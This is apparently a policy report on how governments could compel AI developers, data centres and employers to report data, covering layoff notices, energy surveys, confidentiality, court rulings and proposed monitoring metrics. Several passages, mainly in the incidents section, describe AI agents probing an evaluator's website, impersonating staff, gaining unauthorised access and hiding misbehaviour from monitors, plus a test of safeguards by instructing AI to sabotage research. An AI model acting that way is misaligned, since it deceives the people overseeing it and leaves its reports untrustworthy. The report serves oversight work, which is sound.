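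A low response rate makes totals too small and can also distort averages. Suppose the 36% of sites that responded had an average power usage effectiveness of 1.3, while the rest, whose computers used the same amount of energy per site, averaged 1.6. The true average would be about 1.5, but the published figure would be 1.3. Operators of efficient data centres probably keep better records and have less to be embarrassed about, so it is plausible that the published figure would be too low.

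The Commission and national governments must keep each data centre's figures confidential. A town deciding whether to allow another data centre therefore can't look up how much water the existing one uses, even though its operator has to report it. Researchers also can't compare companies' efficiency.

### New York's question about automation

In March 2025 New York became the first US state to ask about automation in mass-layoff notices. Employers with at least 50 full-time workers in the state must generally warn the Department of Labor 90 days before a large layoff. The department added a box to the form for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation is a reason for the job losses. Those that tick it must specify the technology, such as AI or robots.

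Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since the change, and that none had ticked the box to name automation as a cause.

Employers elsewhere had been much more willing to mention AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons companies give publicly for job cuts. It attributed about 55,000 of the 1.2 million US job cuts in 2025 to AI. That is less than 5%, so a small sample of New York employers might contain few AI cases. But the fact that no employer ticked the box suggests that the form is a poor way to measure AI-related job losses, especially as the state mainly penalises employers for failing to give notice, not for giving the wrong reason.

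Amazon shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI caused job cuts. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce the company's office workforce over the next few years. After Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October, he said they were not really driven by AI, "not right now", and attributed them to the company's culture. Both statements could be sincere. A company may remove layers of management because they slow it down, and be more willing to do so because it expects AI to take over some of the work.

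### The Warner–Hawley bill

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want to put such questions to employers across the country. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in November 2025, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter. They would state how many people they had:

- laid off substantially because AI had replaced or automated their work;
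- hired because of AI;
- retrained because of AI.

They would also have to count the vacancies they left unfilled because of AI. The department would publish summaries, and it could write rules extending the requirements to some privately held companies.

The bill would improve on New York's form by covering hiring and retraining as well as job losses, and by including unfilled vacancies, which never appear in layoff notices. However, because the bill uses the word "substantially", each company would decide how large a role AI must have played in a decision before the job counted.

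The bill went to the Senate's labour committee and had not become law by mid-October 2026. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Why an employer's explanation is weak evidence

An employer may not know how many of its job losses were caused by AI. Suppose a company with 400 customer service workers loses a tenth of its customers in the year it introduces a chatbot, and then dismisses 60 people. The fall in business might explain 40 of the dismissals, and the chatbot the other 20. But perhaps without the chatbot the company would have kept all 60 workers and looked for new customers. To decide which explanation is right, managers would have to know what they would have done without AI, and there is no record of that.

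Employers also have reasons to give whichever explanation for job losses suits them. A listed company may prefer to tell investors that it is automating rather than that it hired too many people or lost sales. It may tell its staff, a union or a state official something different. Compulsion does little to correct this because an official can check the number of dismissals against payroll records but has no similar way to check the reason for them.

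Many jobs are also lost without layoffs. If 15% of those 400 workers leave voluntarily each year, the company can cut 60 jobs in a year by not replacing them. It would file no layoff notice, and the people affected would be applicants who never got an interview. The Warner–Hawley bill is meant to count these vacancies, but a company that no longer needs a position may never record it as vacant.

Job losses may also occur at a company other than the one using AI. If publishers start using AI to translate manuals, a translation agency may have to close. The agency could truthfully tell the state that it had lost its customers, and the publishers could truthfully say that they had dismissed nobody. The state would then record no layoffs caused by AI, even though the translators had lost their jobs because of it.

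### How the Census Bureau counts AI users

Asking whether a company uses AI should be easier than asking why it dismissed people. The US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses and produces results every two weeks. But the answers still depend heavily on how the question is worded.

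Until late 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. About 10% said yes that autumn. In November the bureau broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

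A monitoring body has to treat November 2025 as the start of a new series, because joining the two series would make AI adoption appear to have grown by 80% in a matter of weeks. The broader question is probably better, since many companies use AI mainly for marketing, correspondence and accounts. The bureau could have made the break easier to interpret by asking each half of the sample a different version of the question for several months.

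Both percentages also count every business equally. In a group of 100 businesses, one might have 1,000 employees and the other 99 five each. If only the largest uses AI, the adoption rate is 1% of businesses, but that business employs two thirds of the workers. An economist interested in jobs would want the share of workers.

The survey is voluntary. Congress lets the bureau compel businesses to answer some of its other surveys, including the Annual Business Survey, which has also asked about AI. A company can be fined for refusing to answer those, and fined more for a deliberately false answer. Making the survey compulsory would reduce the risk that businesses interested in AI are the most likely to reply, but it would not have prevented the jump from 10% to 18%, because the question caused that.

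The bureau also asked AI users about their staff in a supplement that ran from December 2023 to February 2024. Many said AI was doing tasks their employees used to do, but few said they had reduced their workforce as a result. This is evidence that automating a task doesn't necessarily eliminate a job, though it is now almost three years old.

### Confidentiality and candour

The EIA plans to collect its new data-centre figures under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. It could then use the answers only for statistics, and an employee who disclosed an answer in identifiable form could go to prison for up to five years. Many of the EIA's other compulsory surveys lack this protection, and the EIA warns companies on those forms that other federal agencies may obtain their answers for regulation or law enforcement.

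Legal protection for census returns became stronger after a dispute between the FTC and the St. Regis Paper Company. In the 1950s the FTC was investigating the company and ordered it to hand over its copies of its census returns. The company argued that the returns were confidential. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the law bound the Census Bureau but did not protect copies in the company's own files. A company's frank answers to the bureau could therefore be used against it. Congress extended the protection to these copies the following year.

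Companies will probably be more candid when their answers cannot be used to punish them, but direct evidence is limited. In a 1995 review of experiments, Eleanor Singer and colleagues found that promises of confidentiality made people somewhat more willing to answer sensitive questions but made little difference to other questions. Those experiments involved individuals, and companies with lawyers may respond differently.

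New York's compulsory layoff notices, which are public, can be roughly compared with a voluntary, confidential survey of businesses that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ran in its region in 2025. About 1% of service companies in the survey said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, while no employer in Bloomberg's count of the notices had reported doing so. Employers may be more candid in private, but the Fed also surveyed companies too small to have to file a notice, and 1% is close enough to zero that chance could explain much of the gap.

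The law Trump signed in December 2026 aims to stop electricity suppliers from passing the extra cost of serving a large new data centre on to other customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity markets, would need its own figures to enforce that rule, because data centres' answers to the EIA's survey are confidential and it could not use them for enforcement. 商傳媒 reports that the commission has approved a proposal for suppliers to list customers using 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads, so the largest operators' consumption may end up in two sets of government records.

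## Whether compulsion gives better information than cooperation

A legal duty can make a company answer a question, but it can't ensure that the answer is frank or useful. The seven cases differ in who must answer and on what terms, and those terms affect the quality of the data.

| Case | Who must answer | What triggers the duty | Permitted purpose | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty | Series over time? |
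|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage studies and negotiated access | Nobody | The developer's own choice | Whatever the developer allows | Everyone for studies; a government body for model tests | None | Yes for studies, until the developer changes or ends them |
| EU AI Act requests | Providers of general-purpose AI models | A Commission demand | Checking compliance, or the scientific panel's tasks | The AI Office, and the panel for its own requests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not so far |
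| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | A model release, a critical incident or a regular deadline | Oversight of catastrophic risk | Everyone for frameworks and model reports; officials for the rest | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Possibly, through annual summaries from 2027 |
| Biden's reporting order (revoked) | Developers of very large models and owners of large clusters | Current or planned training, or possession of a cluster | National defence | Federal officials | $10,000 and a year in prison | No, only one known survey |
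| FTC study orders | Companies the commissioners choose | An order after a vote | General studies within the FTC's authority | The FTC, and the public if it releases a report | Several hundred dollars a day, then contempt of court | No, though the statute allows annual reports |
| DSA data access for vetted researchers | Very large platforms and search engines | An approved research application | Research on systemic risks in the EU | The researchers, who must publish their results | 6% of worldwide turnover | Only for the period the regulator approves |
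| Energy and job statistics | Data-centre operators and large employers | A survey, an annual deadline or a mass layoff | Statistics only, for the planned US energy survey; wider elsewhere | Mostly totals, but New York's layoff notices are public | Over $10,000 a day for ignoring a compulsory US energy survey; varies elsewhere | Yes for the EU's data centres; planned in the US |

None of these authorities has yet collected regular data on AI using questions it was free to choose. The FTC and the AI Office can ask about a wide range of company practices, but neither has asked every major developer the same questions at regular intervals. The EU's data-centre reports are due every year, but their fixed questions don't cover how much electricity is used for AI.

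Officials also leave much of the information they compel unpublished. The answers to the AI Office's requests and the FTC's chatbot study have not been released, so the most detailed public figures on chatbot use still come from the companies' own studies.

Large penalties have not reliably produced data. The DSA allows larger fines than the AI Act, yet vetted researchers requesting data under the DSA had apparently received nothing after months, while the AI Office received answers about security within weeks. The length of the procedure seems to have mattered more than the size of the fine.

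### Confidential reporting in aviation

The main argument for cooperation is that people tell officials more when the officials can't use the answers against them. American aviation is the usual example. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

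The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, started a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, so in 1976 NASA, which has no authority over them, began to receive the reports instead. NASA staff remove identifying details before they add a report to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an inadvertent violation from another source, it normally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within ten days and has a clean recent record.

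NASA has received more than two million confidential reports, many of them about near misses of the kind that SB 53 mostly leaves out. But NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs. Reports about one runway could double because it has become more dangerous, or because pilots have heard that it is dangerous. American aviation uses compulsion to count accidents. US law requires aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, which the NTSB then investigates.

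A pilot can report a mistake without asking an employer, but the evidence of an AI incident is usually in logs that the developer controls. The FAA's flight data programme is therefore a closer match than pilot reporting. Participating airlines record what happens on routine flights and share the results in aggregate, and the FAA promises not to use the data for enforcement except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing. Because the recordings include uneventful flights, analysts can calculate how often problems occur.

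Penalties may also discourage companies from recording problems. The AI Office can fine a provider for withholding its incident log, but a provider that records few incidents has little to withhold, and its lawyers may warn that a detailed log could become evidence. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the records that companies chose not to make. A duty to keep specified records would reduce the problem. A regulator's promise of leniency would not remove it entirely, since customers and investors could still sue.

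### What voluntary reporting leaves out

Confidentiality can't help with developers that never take part, and their absence can distort an average, as in the earlier example of four developers. A duty that covers every developer removes this source of error.

Compulsion also lets an authority set one definition for all developers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to adopt each other's units. The authority could stop a company from ending a data series when the results become embarrassing, which may be when a monitoring body most needs the data.

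Cooperation may depend on compulsion. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that offered lower penalties to companies that reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced certain enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. OpenAI's offer of a model to the European Commission shortly before access became compulsory fits this pattern. However, AI developers may fear discovery less, because an inspector can probably find an illegal chemical discharge more easily than an AI agent's misconduct in a private log.

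### Compulsory reports with protection from penalties

Denmark combined compulsion with cooperation in 2001. A new law required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents and made failure to report an offence. It also kept the reports confidential and ruled out punishment for those who reported promptly, except in cases of accidents or gross negligence. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), reports in Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

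Flying in Denmark is unlikely to have become 60 times as dangerous in a year, so most of the increase probably came from people reporting a larger share of incidents. Publicity may explain some of it, and because the duty to report and the protection for those who reported began together, we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. But the figures do suggest that a compulsory system need not discourage candour.

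A 2014 EU regulation similarly requires people and organisations in aviation to report listed events but forbids authorities from using the reports to assign blame. Governments generally may not punish an inadvertent breach that they know about only from such a report, but they can still act on wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

Financial incentives help explain why protection matters. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that would cost it $50 million in penalties if officials knew, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that they will find out on their own. The penalty for failing to report is $1 million, the maximum under SB 53. Reporting the incident would cost $50 million, while concealing it would cost $5.1 million on average, a tenth of the combined penalties.

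To make reporting cheaper than concealment by changing only one thing, lawmakers would have to raise the penalty for concealment above $450 million, ensure that officials discover about 98% of concealed incidents, or reduce the penalties after an honest report to less than $5.1 million. Real companies also worry about their reputations and about employees who might talk, so the necessary reduction could be smaller.

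Protection could let a company avoid responsibility for an incident by reporting it. Lawmakers can limit this by barring officials from using the report itself while letting them act on other evidence. If such a rule had covered the Hugging Face attack, California could still have relied on what the victim disclosed. Deaths and serious injuries are harder to hide, so protection adds less information there and seems harder to justify. It is much easier to justify for near misses, which may leave no trace outside the company.

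### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that compel speech, including some reports by companies. Courts are more lenient towards laws that compel commercial speech, such as factual product information that customers can use. They usually apply "strict scrutiny" to other compelled speech, a test that few laws pass because the government must show a compelling interest and no less restrictive way of serving it.

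In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the social network X challenged a 2022 California law on content moderation. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on contested subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

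The law might still have failed in court if the reports had been confidential. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that companies assess, in confidential reports, how their products might expose children to harmful content.

The court has been more favourable to laws that require companies to report figures about their own products. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judge Lucy Koh and one colleague upheld an Oregon law that requires drug makers to explain large price increases and report their costs, revenue and profits. Koh compared these duties to other routine reports to government, such as medical device makers' reports of adverse events. The third judge objected to making companies explain their pricing strategy, but accepted the duty to report basic figures such as revenue.

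On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel made a similar distinction in a dispute over California's climate disclosure laws. According to *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the court let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It held that California probably could not require figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions, or assessments of how climate change might affect a company's business. The National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) says the ruling was preliminary and either side could seek further review.

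By this reasoning, a state could probably require a developer to report its number of users, its data centres' electricity use and how often its agents left their test environments. It would have more trouble requiring a forecast of job losses, an estimate of how many workers customers had replaced, or a count of conversations that the developer considered politically biased. SB 53's requirement to publish risk assessments could also be open to challenge because the assessments involve predictions, though California could reply that the assessments concern the safety of the developer's own product.

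In the climate ruling, the court also treated voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative. A state defending a compulsory AI statistic under strict scrutiny would therefore need evidence that voluntary disclosure had failed, such as gaps in a data series or developers that published nothing.

A pending case applies these ideas to AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a legal blog, lists the twelve required topics, including the data's sources, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, reasoning that the information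 would help people choose between models.

xAI appealed, and Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of its arguments at a hearing on 18 November. They cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosure. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked the court to review such transparency laws under a relaxed standard. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

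The US Supreme Court could change the rules for all such reports. Drug makers have asked it to overturn the Oregon decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, one of the questions is whether the need to correct "information asymmetries" is enough on its own to justify a state's reporting duty. The Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026) includes a brief from xAI. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the Court asked the federal government for its views on 22 June. The Court does not appear to have decided yet whether to hear the case.

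First Amendment objections can also apply to federal demands, in addition to the *Morton Salt* test for whether a demand is relevant and within the agency's authority. The First Amendment does not limit the European Commission's powers under EU law.

### Trade secrets

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, which the government may not take for public use without compensation. Monsanto had submitted health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides, and objected when the law let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose some of this data and use it to assess competitors' products.

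The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so the government could owe compensation for breaking that guarantee. After 1978, Monsanto knew how the agency might use its data and could not reasonably expect secrecy beyond what the law provided. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not get an order to stop the agency.

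A legislature that wants to publish AI data or share them with researchers should therefore authorise this before collecting them. *Monsanto* does not fully protect AI laws, because the company received permission to sell pesticides in exchange for its data, while US developers generally need no licence to release a model. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made the secret ingredients of tobacco products public.

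xAI made both a trade-secret and a takings argument against AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had spoken too generally about the industry and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. xAI may have a better argument about systems released before California passed the law, since their developers had no warning of the duty.

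Companies can also keep information from the public without winning in court. Oregon's drug-price law lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. By May 2020 companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, and Koh notes that the state had never published anything covered by such a claim. The court rejected the industry's general challenge to the publication power. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, argues in its petition that the court's reasoning would prevent manufacturers from ever bringing a takings claim.

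If AI developers often claimed secrecy, a small monitoring body could not examine every claim. A law could instead list a few figures that companies may not withhold from publication, such as total users or electricity consumption. Trade-secret protection is most likely to prevent the publication of training methods, detailed datasets and security measures. It is much less likely to prevent an authority from collecting them in confidence or publishing broad totals.

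### Self-incrimination in EU investigations

A company under investigation by the European Commission must supply facts and documents even if they help prove that it broke the law, but the Commission can't make it admit the infringement. The Court of Justice set this limit in *Orkem v Commission* (1989). The Commission was investigating Orkem, a French chemicals company, over a suspected plastics cartel. The Court allowed factual questions about meetings and who attended them, but struck out questions that would have made Orkem acknowledge its part in price-fixing.

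This rule comes from competition law but protects general rights of defence, so it very probably applies under the AI Act. The AI Office could ask how many times a provider's agents had gained unauthorised access to outside computers, and when, but it could not require the provider to state how many serious incidents it had illegally failed to report. Most monitoring questions ask for numbers, dates or descriptions, so *Orkem* does little to prevent them.

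Individuals have more protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that an individual can refuse to give answers that might expose them to criminal punishment or a comparable administrative penalty. Similarly, in the US, a company can't use the Fifth Amendment to withhold its records, but an executive can refuse to give incriminating testimony. Interviews with employees may therefore produce less information than written questions to the company.

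### Who should receive the data

A body that both monitors and enforces can act immediately on what it learns, but companies have good reason to answer it cautiously. A monitoring body can still have the power to compel data if enforcement is left to someone else. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena records and testimony after a plane crash, but it can't fine an airline or set safety rules. US law also bars the use of its conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in damages suits. Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly so that it could criticise the government's safety regulators.

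The European Commission could make a similar separation internally. Its statistical office, Eurostat, must already restrict confidential statistical data to statistical use, with a limited exception for scientific research. If Eurostat collected regular figures on AI, the AI Office would have to use its own powers to gather evidence against a particular provider.

A body that promotes the industry may avoid questions whose answers could discourage investment. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it neglected safety. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a government department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which has told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.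 Both arrangements give officials a reason to choose subjects and publication dates that suit the industry, though neither proves that the test results are biased.

If the body answers to a minister or president, politicians may also pressure its staff. On 1 August 2025, hours after the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak job figures, President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Her successors know that an unwelcome report on AI-related job losses could get them dismissed. A fixed term with dismissal only for misconduct would offer some protection, as would announcing release dates a year ahead, but a government could still cut the body's budget.

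Even an independent monitoring body would need to warn an enforcement agency about some dangers. A broad exception to confidentiality for such warnings would make companies treat the body as an enforcer, while a very narrow one could leave its staff unable to warn anyone about a dangerous model. NASA passes on aviation reports that concern crimes or accidents but protects reports of ordinary near misses. A monitoring body for AI could start with the same rule and add an exception for imminent threats to life.

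## Which compelled data would improve tracking

Every compulsory question takes up a company's time and an official's attention, so a monitoring body has to choose its questions carefully. A data item is worth compelling if it passes five tests:

- Only the developer holds it, so that a survey or a public source would not do.
- Every developer can define it in the same way.
- Someone outside the company can check it.
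- A change in it would alter a reasonable person's judgement of whether AI's spread is going well.
- The cost to users' privacy and to companies' legitimate secrets is acceptable.

Six kinds of data are plausible candidates, though none easily passes all five tests: incidents, the share of AI research done by AI, computing power, everyday use, signs of distress among users, and safety tests of internal models.

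### An early proposal for monitoring AI in use

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should link information on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what effects follow. It compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration links a drug's effects across the population to what individual doctors observe. The paper also lists figures that governments could start requesting, such as the total volume of use, use by sector and region, minutes of downtime, and the number of refused requests and closed accounts.

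The developer does not always hold these figures. Duolingo, a language-learning app, has built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft has hosted a model made by the French company Mistral. In such cases, the app's owner knows most about how people use the model, and the host can measure how much they use it. If someone runs an open model on a private computer, there may be no record for an authority to demand. A reporting duty that covered only developers would therefore miss some use, so it would need to cover large hosts as well.

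Stein and colleagues see a place for both voluntary and compulsory data collection. For compulsory collection, they point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys.

### Incidents and the activity behind them

An incident count is of little use without a denominator, the amount of activity behind it. Suppose a developer reports 10 incidents in one quarter, when its AI agents complete 1 million runs, and 20 in the next, when they complete 4 million. Suppose also that better monitoring raises the share of incidents it detects from 25% to 50%. If it reports every incident it detects, the count doubles while the actual rate falls from 40 to 10 incidents per million runs.

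| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 4 million |
| Incidents reported | 10 | 20 |
| Reported rate per million runs | 10 | 5 |
| Share of incidents detected | 25% | 50% |
| Actual incidents | 40 | 40 |
| Actual rate per million runs | 40 | 10 |

The count doubles and the reported rate halves, but the true rate falls by three quarters. The reported rate can also fall while the true rate rises. If the share detected had fallen from 50% to 12.5%, perhaps because agents had become better at hiding what they did, the true rate would have doubled from 20 to 40 per million while the reported rate still halved.

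Small counts also vary by chance. If the reported rate had not changed and the incidents were independent, there would still be about a 6% chance of ten or more of the 30 reports falling in the first quarter. A monitoring body should wait for several quarters of data, or combine several developers' figures, before announcing a trend.

Anthropic has published the best voluntary figure of this kind. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company's research and engineering agents made more than 1 billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or roughly 21,000. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those go to human reviewers.

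The figure is weak because it depends on what Anthropic's own monitoring software blocks. A lower rate next year could mean that the agents behave better, the software misses more, or the agents divide the same work into more decisions. Hours of agent activity would be a steadier denominator than decisions or runs, since a run can last a few minutes or most of a day.

Developers can at least estimate how much their monitors miss. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how AI is changing AI research. For one of them, a company would run an AI system in a sealed copy of its working environment, instruct it to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, and record how many attempts the company's safeguards caught. If they caught 50 out of 100, officials could use 50% as a first estimate of the share of misbehaviour detected. The estimate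 would be rough, because a system that misbehaves on instruction may be easier to catch than one that does so unprompted.

Defining incidents is a harder problem. Chan and colleagues note that an apparent act of sabotage may result from an ambiguous instruction or a lack of ability. An attack by hundreds of agents could also count as one incident or hundreds. A monitoring body would have to write rules for such cases, and some of those rules would be arbitrary.

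Outsiders can check some incident reports because they were the victims themselves. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on three events in October, when agents probed its website and impersonated its staff during a test by an outside evaluator. Epoch AI made the incident public. Evaluators run agents too, so a duty to report incidents should cover them as well as developers.

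### AI's share of a developer's own research

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. "Led" refers to level 4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

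To produce the figure, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 groups of varying detail. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work is the best figure available, but it has two weaknesses. The percentage will be wrong if the model misjudges how much work it does, and it also depends on how much weight the company gives a small code fix compared with a decision about the next training run. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method across companies. *Anthropic says Claude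 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could reproduce its measurements with outside validation.

Simpler measures have done no better. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. As Tom's Hardware notes, the company acknowledged that lines of code are a poor measure and that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the same figure to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

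Asking staff is also unreliable. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether its model could do the work of a junior researcher. According to METR's full review, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

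Chan and colleagues think four of their measures would suit confidential reports to governments: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the uses of computing power, and the "capital share" of research spending. A company could calculate the capital share from its existing accounts:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

A developer that spent $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else would have a capital share of 75%. The share should rise as AI replaces human work, but it can also change for other reasons. If computing became a third cheaper and the company bought the same amount, the share would fall to 67% even if the division of work between people and AI stayed the same.

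Chan and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which affects any measure of automation. Research may depend on one human step long after AI has taken over the others. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a person a week. If AI learns to do nine of them almost instantly, the project takes one week instead of ten. When AI learns the last step, the measured share of automation rises only from 90% to 100%, but the project now takes almost no time. The measure would understate the most important change, and officials would see that change only after it had happened.

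It is also unclear what officials should do with the figure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what value would indicate excessive risk and points out that Anthropic has proposed no level at which its figures would trigger limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants policymakers to set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage companies that cross them to move resources elsewhere. Such thresholds would make the share matter much more, but would also give companies more reason to understate it.

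### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest item to check, because a developer's figures should roughly match its cloud providers' invoices, its chip purchases and the electricity its data centres use. Chan and colleagues say companies probably already track their computing closely, because they need to plan and pay for it.

Companies publish very little of this data. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing the computing power used for their initial training runs, according to Chan and colleagues. The best recent voluntary figure comes from Anthropic, which said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Business Today reports that Anthropic called these estimates conservative and noted that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

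One week is also too short a sample. If a company began a large training run the following week, the safety share could fall sharply even though every safety researcher was still working. Quarterly figures would smooth out much of this variation.

A breakdown of a company's computing power by use is more informative for tracking than the total. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the amount that the company's internal AI systems use with the amount that serves customers. If internal use grew much faster, AI would probably be doing more of the research.

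Some terms would need careful definition. When a model writes practice problems for its successor, for example, one company might count the computing as training and another as internal use. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, since the figures show competitors how large a company's resources are and how it uses them. An authority could collect the figures in confidence but would probably have to publish only industry-wide shares.

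### Use by occupation, sector and country

The usage studies by Anthropic and OpenAI still contain the best voluntary figures, but many of those figures are only relative. For example, Anthropic has reported that the United States accounts for 21.6% of global use of the Claude app, which does not show how many Americans use it.

Figures for consumer products also represent business use poorly. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, coding made up 44% of business customers' traffic through Anthropic's API in 2025, compared with 36% on the Claude app. Nearly 80% of the business interactions were automated.

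Compelling developers to report totals would improve tracking most. Each developer could report its active users and conversations by country, using a shared definition of "active". For business customers, Stein and colleagues suggest reporting the volume of use by Standard Industrial Classification code, the system that statistical offices already use to sort companies into sectors. Developers may object that this would show competitors where demand is growing. Stein and colleagues accept that the data are sensitive, but think publishing a limited amount could encourage useful competition.

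Monitoring bodies should require developers to report the main purposes for which people use their systems, but should leave data on occupations to statistical offices. A conversation log shows what task a user wants help with but doesn't show their job. For example, a nurse and an accountant may both ask for help with a spreadsheet. Statistical offices can use household surveys to ask people what they do for a living and whether they use AI at work.

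### Signs of distress or dependence

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the most detailed voluntary figures on users in distress. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap with each other and with the 0.15% who showed signs of emotional attachment. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put its weekly users at 800 million. That would mean about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second.

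OpenAI gave no earlier figures, so readers could not tell whether the problem was growing. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because its definitions and methods would change. An authority could require companies to measure under both the old and new definitions.

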